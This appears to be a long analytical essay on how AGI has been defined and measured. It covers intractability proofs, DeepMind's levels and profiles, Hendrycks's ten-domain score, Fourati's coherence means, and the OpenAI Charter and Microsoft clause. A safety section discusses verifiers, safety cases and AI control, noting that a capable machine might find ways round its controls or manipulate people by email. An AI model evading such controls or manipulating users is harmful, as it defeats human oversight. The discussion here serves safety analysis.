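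Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of that string.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and |*B*| is how many there are.
- *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*.
- *ε*(*n*) (epsilon) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations grow longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

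Suppose there are 50 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation. A program that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time. If situations are *n* = 100 digits long and the required margin over chance is 1/*n*, or one percentage point, Dr Ingenia's program passes with 21%. The learning method may fail to find such a program on 99 attempts out of 100.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable, meaning that the work grows unmanageably fast as situations get longer. For *n* = 100, a computer doing a billion steps per second needs a thousandth of a second to run a method that takes *n*³ steps, but about 40 trillion years to run one that takes 2ⁿ steps. More exactly, they claim that the problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

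The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples from some source, each a string of digits labeled 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, and it must determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

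The rest of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, say with 600 right out of 1,000, a good short program exists. Otherwise, none does.
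5. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. They think any AI system that appears in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend the result to single abilities such as language or reasoning, which also have to deal with an unlimited range of situations. Building the mind piece by piece would not help, they argue, because an efficient way to make the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to make the whole.

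### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the mistake is in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a program can imitate efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that the puzzle has no special connection to human thought. A method could therefore be excellent at learning how people behave and useless on the puzzle, without contradiction.

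The proof does succeed if the method has to work on every such source. But then it shows only that no method can efficiently learn everything an efficient program can do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Some of these sources produce their labels with cryptographic functions, which are designed to stop anyone from working backwards from the results.

Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, to show how much the proof would rule out. The mathematics stays the same, so recognising those pictures should also be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is a trivial task.

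Photographs and human behaviour both have a great deal of structure that a learning method can use. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. Many problems that are hard in general are easy in particular cases. No efficient method is known for deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together when each can be met in several ways, but a computer can decide this quickly when each can be met in only two. The critics would therefore have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

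They might try to do this by pointing out that a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the written working, which could make learning much easier. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key of an unbreakable cipher, no learning method can predict the result, but no human could either, so the example has no bearing on human-level intelligence.

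A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. This reverses the usual complaint about AGI, because builders can experiment without a definition, whereas someone who wants to prove that they must fail has to define what they would fail to produce. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and nobody has proved that it is.

Language models provide some evidence about the low standard that Dr Ingenia fails to meet. In their case, the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word. If 100 words out of 50,000 would continue the passage naturally, a random choice succeeds 0.2% of the time, and current models do far better. van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems do not meet even this standard. They could say that text is a small part of human behaviour and that the difficulty grows with the complexity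 of the situation. But the theorem does not specify the size at which learning should start to fail, so it is hard to test against real systems.

Dr Ingenia has perfect data and a formula that specifies exactly what the program must do. A sound version of the proof would therefore show that learning takes too long even with an exact specification.

### Research on a goal that nobody has defined

Other critics accept that companies may build something impressive but object to how the pursuit of AGI affects research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. The second is bad science, including underspecified claims that no result could refute. The other four are presenting political choices as purely technical, adopting goals because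 of luck or money, putting off decisions by calling a tool "general", and excluding the people and disciplines that should help choose the goals.

The argument runs:

1. Good research needs a goal specific enough for a result to count against a claim.
2. "AGI" is not specific enough, and people who use the word often don't notice that they mean different things.
3. So making AGI the main goal of AI research makes the research worse.

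The illusion that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe comes from treating a dispute over a word as settled. They don't object to disputed words as such. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms have several mathematical definitions that cannot all hold at once, and they argue openly about which values each one serves. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's measure as one example of a definition that leaves its values unexamined, which fits what happened with the choice of reference machine.

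They identify several ways vagueness damages experiments. One is borrowing a word for a human faculty without checking that it fits, as when a research team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". Another is mixing up exploratory research, which looks for something interesting, with confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Suppose a team tries a model on thirty kinds of puzzle, finds that it does well on family trees, and then writes as though it had set out to test reasoning about families. With thirty attempts, one good result may be luck. A vague goal makes this mistake easier to make because almost any success can count as progress towards the goal.

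"General" has the same problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings, among them the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, its results on tasks it wasn't trained on, and whether its performance surprises people. A team can improve a system in one of these senses and report that it has become more general.

Line 3 is the weak point. Most of their examples come from machine learning in general, and they acknowledge that the problems predate the enthusiasm for AGI. A specific goal also doesn't guarantee good research. SWE-bench Verified had an entirely specific goal, and many of its tasks were still faulty. To show that the goal of AGI makes these problems worse, someone would have to compare teams that pursue it with similar teams that don't.

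Cancer research suggests that a broad goal can do little harm if each study is specific. "Curing cancer" covers a great many diseases, but researchers running a drug trial state in advance which patients they will treat and what result would count as success. AI researchers could likewise keep AGI as a distant aim and specify each experiment in advance. The comparison is limited because AI companies announce AGI itself, which is like a drug company announcing a cure for cancer in general, and no drug company does that.

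Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a similar answer, that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. They reply that people usually want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, whereas they recommend pursuing many goals. They also think the word will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it. They admit they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. Some history supports their case for variety. Most researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the networks' revival owed a good deal to the luck of having suitable computer chips. They also want more people to have a say in the goals, including users, the workers who label data, and experts in the fields that AI is supposed to take over.

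### Settling the definition before the verdict

Aguilera Briones, whose proposal dates from June 2026, wants people to choose a definition before they argue about whether a system meets it. He doesn't offer a new one. He suggests putting five questions to each candidate and rating the answers high, partial or low:

- Can people turn the definition into a test whose result competent judges would accept?
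- Does it require breadth, across a range fixed before anyone has seen the machine's results?
- Does it say whether the machine must set its own goals?
- Does it state exactly what the machine has to match?
- Does the same rule give comparable verdicts over time?

He then asks who wrote the definition, who gains if a machine meets it, who certifies that it has, who can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. He reports these answers separately because a company can write a clear definition and still be the only judge of whether its product qualifies.

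None of the definitions he examined rated high on all five questions. The definition people usually rely on when they say AGI has arrived, being better than people at many tasks, rated partial on the first question and low on the rest. Chollet's definition rated high on three. It rated only partial on stability, because scores on the first and second versions of ARC aren't directly comparable.

The procedure would improve most arguments about AGI, since it makes people state their terms before they see the results. It may not end the arguments, because people may have to settle several definitions first rather than one. Aguilera Briones chose the questions for one purpose, reaching public verdicts, and he acknowledges that other purposes would need different definitions. For example, someone who wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, but someone deciding whether a contract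 has been fulfilled should not.

He says a definition has to come first only for judging whether AGI has arrived and for laws and contracts that mention it. Research into how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can go ahead without the label. His argument supports the view that people cannot recognise an undefined AGI, but not the view that they cannot build one or make it safe.

### Safety tests without a stated scope

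Gebru and Torres think that they cannot make it safe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report their reason, that engineers test a system under its "standard operating conditions", which is hard if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers try it under the conditions in which people will use it.
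2. They know those conditions from what the system is for.
3. An AGI is for everything.
4. So engineers cannot test whether an AGI is safe.

A lift tester knows the maximum load, the height of the building and how often people will use the lift, so they can add a safety margin and test the worst combinations. A machine that may be asked to do anything has no equivalent maximum to test against.

The argument depends mainly on line 2, which is only partly true. Conditions of use also depend on where people put a machine and what they connect it to. A railway company could use a very general model only to answer questions about train times, with no access to anything else, and test that service thoroughly. The product would then have a defined scope even though the model has none. Restricting use in this way does not help with a product sold as a general worker.

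A more ambitious reply is to specify what must not happen instead of what the machine can do. In a small precedent from ordinary software, the people who repaired the Java version of TimSort proved a safety property without proving that the program sorts.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose doing this for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is right.

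Suppose an AI controls a valve on a tank that may burst if the pressure goes above 10 bar. The pressure is now 8 bar, and according to the world model, opening the valve raises it by between 0.5 and 1.5 bar a minute. If the AI asks to open the valve for one minute, the verifier allows it, because the pressure could reach 9.5 bar at most. If the AI asks for two minutes, the verifier refuses, because the pressure could reach 11 bar. The verifier doesn't need a definition of intelligence to make these decisions, or information about why the AI made the request.

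This also answers part of an objection from Deutsch. He argues that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think without running it, and that a program confined to some range of ideas would not be an AGI. The verifier restricts only what the machine does to the valve, not what it thinks. Deutsch would still object on moral grounds, because he regards an AGI as a person and external control of one as slavery.

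The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. If the model misses that a worn valve can raise the pressure by 2.5 bar a minute, the verifier will approve a step that takes the tank to 10.5 bar. Engineers can measure valves, but a general machine would also act on people, markets and other machines. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about complex systems is therefore a much stronger objection to the guarantee than to the builders' approach. A company can make a machine that talks to people without being able to predict what they will do, but it would have to predict this to prove that the conversations will never do serious harm.

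A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It requires less than proof. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have written safety cases for decades, and OpenAI made a proposal about safety cases for AI in September 2026. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes several arguments that an AI developer could make, including that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that it is capable but the controls around it would prevent one.

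Neither argument needs a definition of AGI, but both depend on facts about the machine's abilities. A developer who says that a model cannot break into a power station's computers has to measure its hacking ability, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain such measurements can be. The evidence that controls are strong comes from attempts to get round them, and a more capable machine may find a way that nobody tried. A "particular use in a particular setting" is also what Gebru and Torres say an AGI lacks.

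The remaining difficulty is writing down the harms. A general assistant might be able to spend its owner's money and send emails. The owner can set a rule that it never spends more than £100 without permission, and ordinary software can enforce that rule however clever the assistant is. A rule against manipulating people by email is much harder to write, because honest persuasion and manipulation may use the same words, and the difference can depend on what the reader already believes. A programmer could forbid certain phrases or have a second model judge each message, but both would be proxies for the harm.

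## Levels and ability profiles, 2023 to 2026

Critics say the concept of AGI lacks a list of abilities, and several groups have tried to supply one. Legg and Hutter had looked for a single formula and Chollet for a single kind of test. The newer proposals divide general intelligence into parts and compare machines with people on each.

### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviewed nine accounts of AGI and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's goal of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. It then proposed a grid with rows for performance and two columns for generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks,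 including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
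| 4. Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group, which changes with the task. For writing in English, the group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models of September 2023 competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics, and so placed the models at level 1.

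Several older definitions fit within the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already general corresponds to Emerging AGI, most definitions correspond to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's corresponds to Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may only be referring to different levels.

Morris and colleagues also answer some questions that other definitions leave open. In their framework, physical skills make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require them. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if the law or public opinion prevents its use. Consciousness is irrelevant, and they rate autonomy on a separate scale.

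"Levels of AGI" does not settle which tasks count or what share of them is "most". It says that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark of tasks, and it discusses what the benchmark would need but does not supply one. Suppose a system reaches the 60th percentile on 70 of 100 tasks and the 30th on the rest. It is Competent if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 90%. Adding another 50 tasks that the system does badly would lower its share of successes to 47%, and it would then fail under either reading.

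Aguilera Briones rates the levels high for treating breadth explicitly and for stating the role of autonomy. He rates them partial on what a machine has to match, because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and partial on stability, because no procedure governs changes to the levels or benchmarks. He also notes that choosing the benchmark and certifying the results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

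Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns, narrow and general, and in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) they replace them with five grades of generality. One grade requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes the grades as based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. Finer grades are an improvement, since a system that does twenty kinds of work is neither narrow nor fully general, but somebody still has to list the domains before counting them.

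*Unsocial Intelligence* groups the levels with definitions that start from an apparently neutral aim, here a common language for comparing models. Choosing the tasks makes the aim less neutral, because Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons, and people differ in what they value.

Engineers cannot build a system from the levels, because a percentile ranks a finished system but does not describe what to build. Without a list of tasks, examiners can use the levels only for rough grading.

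### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence.

The theory comes from more than a century of work with factor analysis, in which psychologists give many people many mental tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember long lists of words also tend to remember long lists of digits, but are no better than others at picturing a rotated shape, they infer that memory and visual ability are partly separate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests follow it.

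Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each one a tenth of the total score. They excluded physical skills.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
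| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
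| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | | **27** | **57** |

Examiners score a domain by testing its narrow abilities. In general knowledge, the five subjects are worth two points each. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows that the points for on-the-spot reasoning are uneven. Induction, or finding the rule behind some examples, is worth four points. Deduction and working out what other people think are worth two each, and planning is worth one. The last point is for adaptation, or discovering an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 earned two of the four points for induction, none for adaptation and all the others, for a score of 7 out of 10.

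Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks in this domain include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and keeping to a user's corrections over time without a reminder. Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, which comes from an earlier version of the results. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

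Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their definition is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". It describes kinds of tasks, with examples, and anyone can test a system by hand using the best material available at the time. Developers therefore cannot train a model on a fixed set of answers. But one examiner may choose harder tasks than another and reach a different total for the same model, so the definition is less exact than a score of 57% makes it appear.

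The human standard for comparison is also unclear. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the aims of the Congress of Vienna and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. Yet few individuals could answer all such questions, play along to a beat and do calculus. Full marks may therefore reflect the combined abilities of a small group of educated adults better than those of any one member. Giving the same tasks to a sample of adults would settle this.

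This scheme is mainly for grading, but it can also help engineers decide what to build. A zero for memory storage is close to a requirement that the system retain what a user tells it on Monday and apply it on Friday. A team could write tests for that and design a component to pass them, but it would have to decide whether a searchable file of old conversations counts as memory. The definition describes what the finished machine should do but doesn't explain how to build one machine that does all of it.

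### One number from ten

Adding up the domain scores hides how uneven a machine's abilities are. A machine that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together) of 0%. Neither mean shows which domain is missing. A machine without long-term memory storage might be an excellent adviser for an hour but useless as an employee, whereas one without auditory processing might do most office work perfectly well.

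Fourati argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. He uses a family of means that includes both of the familiar ones:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further below 0, it approaches the lowest score. For the machine with one zero and *p* = ½, the average of the square roots is 0.9, and squaring that gives 81%.

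Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls this a measure of coherence. The last column below shows this average for the machine with one zero.

| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine perfect domains and one zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 81% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
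| Average over the range | 7% | 24% | About 38% |

The two geometric means above zero result from Fourati replacing every zero with a millionth of full marks so that the formulas don't break down. GPT-5 also has a domain with no points, so with a true zero its geometric mean would be 0%. With a billionth instead of a millionth, it would be about 8%.

His other choices matter more. If he had averaged over *p* from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46% from the same data. The 24% is also low mostly because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. He imagined a successor that scored 30% there and was otherwise identical, and reported a large improvement. By his formula, the average over his original range would rise from 24% to about 55%, although the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points.

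Fourati defends the stricter measure mainly by arguing that a system is limited by its weakest part, as when human reasoning depends on working memory. That makes sense for some jobs, but GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so lacking memory storage did not lower its mathematics score. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% and 10% in two configurations. This is weak support, because the stricter measure and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things and a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other.

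He treats his measure as one tool among several and says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. He also recalculated the domain scores from the narrow abilities within each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and to about 5% with an unweighted one, again because it scored zero on one ability, adaptation.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids averaging by setting a pass mark for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or social interaction. A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only if it passes in every family. Aircraft engineers worked this way too. Gilruth didn't let a fighter's quick roll make up for heavy controls, because a pilot needed both to be acceptable.

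An acceptance test is most useful when each ability has its own pass mark, because each failure shows what needs fixing. Setting these marks also requires deciding how much of each ability is enough, which people can avoid when they use an average. Gilruth could base his limits on what pilots found acceptable, but the pass marks for a general machine depend on the work somebody wants it to do.

### DeepMind's profiles

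In March 2026, several of the researchers who proposed the levels returned to the problem of the missing tests. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

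They propose testing in three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, vary in difficulty and format, and undergo an independent check.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty, and report the ten results side by side as a profile.

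The 2026 framework compares machines with a general sample of people, whereas the levels compared them on each task with people who had the relevant skill. A machine that matched the typical doctor on medical questions would be at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but probably above nearly everyone in a general sample. "Better than the median person" is therefore a much lower standard in the 2026 framework for any task that takes special training.

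The standard is also higher than it sounds in another respect. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system is above the human median in all ten faculties, and they say such a system would match at least half of the sample. Most people in the sample would not meet that standard themselves. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real proportion would be higher, but it could not exceed half.

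A profile avoids the problem of averaging because it reports the ten results separately. It also shows combinations of skills that matter for safety and that a total would hide. Morris and colleagues had warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could be dangerous, for instance if it became expert in chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning. Burnell and colleagues add that testers need separate measures of a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, and that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the work it will actually do.

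Nobody can yet carry out the framework's grading plan in full, and its three published profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have seen the answers. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework for Google in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and invited outsiders to build the missing evaluations in a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website.

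New tests will also have to deal with tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because users rely on them together and developers often don't disclose how the parts work. But if a system can search the internet, a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching. Letting the human sample search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues say that treating a harness's effect as a gain in intelligence is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

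### Human abilities as a yardstick

All these schemes take people as their model of general intelligence. The theory that Hendrycks and colleagues use describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may not follow the same pattern. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember a short story until the next day, so an examiner can safely skip the memory test. GPT-5 could do calculus but could not remember a story for that long.

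Burnell and colleagues reply that their list covers what a system can do and makes no claim about how it does it. They expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to machines, and note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance by laser. This is a good defence of the list, because if the aim is to match people, a list of human abilities is the right place to start, even for a machine built quite differently. It is a weaker defence of the scores. Psychologists can estimate a person's memory from a few tasks only because they have found that people who do well on one memory task tend to do well on others. Testers need evidence that the same is true of machines, or far more tasks for each ability.

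Equal weighting is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally to put breadth first, which is a reasonable aim, but how much each ability counts still depends on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten cover memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. Merging those three and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65% with no change in the model. Burnell and colleagues put storing and retrieving information in a single faculty. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, though they want testers to measure it separately. Psychological research can help group abilities, but it doesn't determine how much each should count towards AGI.

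A more radical objection is that matching human breadth wouldn't make a machine general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026 by Judah Goldfeder, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and two colleagues, argues that people are specialists who don't notice their own limits. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so on this view he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

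When LeCun made a similar argument in December 2025, Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

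The objection that human abilities are narrow is probably right, but it does little to undermine the ability profiles. An examiner can check whether a machine matches human breadth without deciding whether that breadth deserves to be called "general". The objection matters more when developers choose their goals, because a checklist of human abilities leaves out useful things that no person can do.

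### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that the idea is close to Chollet's, but they don't call it general and see no reason to use human performance as the benchmark.

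They say a good definition must be achievable, internally consistent and measurable. They use the "no free lunch" theorem to reject definitions that cover every computable task. In its usual form, the theorem shows that no learning method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. This is a good reason not to aim at every problem equally, but it is not a good objection to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight, or to definitions based on human tasks, which are a small and highly structured selection of all possible problems.

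Their own proposal has trouble with the same conditions. A tester who wanted to apply it would have to settle several things first:

- **The tasks.** The summary of the paper limits the human tasks to important ones, but the formal definition includes any task people can do. For tasks beyond human ability, the condition is "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not precisely defined.
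- **The people.** A system that exceeds the average surgeon may be worse than the best one, and the definition doesn't say which of them it has to beat.
- **The speed.** The definition gives no time limit. Nor does it fix how much data and computing power the system may use while it learns.
- **The starting point.** A system that has already practised on similar tasks will learn a new one quickly. Chollet's formula counts such preparation against a system, whereas speed alone rewards it.
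- **The system.** Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. If separate specialists are acceptable, a tester needs to know whether to examine each of them or the method that produced them.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence is currently less well specified than the profile from Hendrycks and colleagues, which at least lists abilities and gives a score for each. It is also less well specified than Chollet's definition because, unlike his, it does not account for prior knowledge and experience. Its advantage is that learning speed applies to machines of any design and can cover tasks that nobody has listed yet.

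Engineers can also train a system for learning speed, which they can't do for a human percentile. In meta-learning, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, a system practises briefly on each of a large number of tasks, and engineers measure how well it then performs and adjust it so that brief practice works better next time. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world, but they admit that their definition doesn't require any particular design. A team could therefore start work from this proposal using tasks of its own choosing, but it would have no agreed way to tell when it had finished.

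## AGI in contracts and bills, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a mission statement that describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The following year it made an agreement with Microsoft under which large sums came to depend on whether anyone had built such systems. By 2026 members of the US Congress were proposing prison sentences for people who build machines that outperform humans.

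### The Charter's wording

Each part of the Charter's definition is ambiguous, although the definition looks more practical than "as capable as a person" because employers pay for work and can judge it. A machine might run an online shop alone for a month but still ask its owner before spending more than $1,000, and the Charter gives no way to tell whether that is "highly" autonomous. "Systems" could mean one machine or a thousand specialised ones, the same gap as in Nilsson's employment test. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each job.

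Whether a machine can do "most" work depends on how people count work. Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each, and a machine outperforms all the office workers but none of the manual ones. It outperforms 40% of the workers, who earn $4 million of the $6.4 million total, or 62.5%. The machine is therefore an AGI if people count work by wages, but not if they count it by number of workers.

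Another problem with counting by wages is that a machine that does a job cheaply tends to lower the pay for that job. If competition from the machine cuts office pay to $20,000, office work falls to 25% of all wages. The machine then no longer qualifies, even though its abilities haven't changed. Using the wages of a fixed year would prevent this, but the Charter doesn't include one.

Paraphrases also change the definition. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. This standard is easier to meet than the Charter's because it excludes manual work and only requires the system to match humans rather than outperform them.

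Benchmarks of paid work are meant to measure the last part of the definition. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

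GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions, whereas workers often have to find out what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used whole freelance projects, and a project counted as a success only if a reasonable client would accept the result. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of them. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the difference between the two benchmarks' results from the same autumn shows how much success depends on the size of the job. Neither benchmark covers manual work, so even a perfect score on both would not show that a machine meets the Charter's definition.

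### The Microsoft agreement

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the agreement between the two companies through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

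Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI had written the public definition, would judge whether its own product qualified, and could end or change Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a much more specific threshold, set in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the report.

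A $100 billion profit threshold is a strange definition of intelligence. An advertising system could earn that much without being general, and a very general machine would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because it protected investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could pay them what it had promised. The reported condition was that the systems *could* generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast prices, sales and costs rather than just read the accounts.

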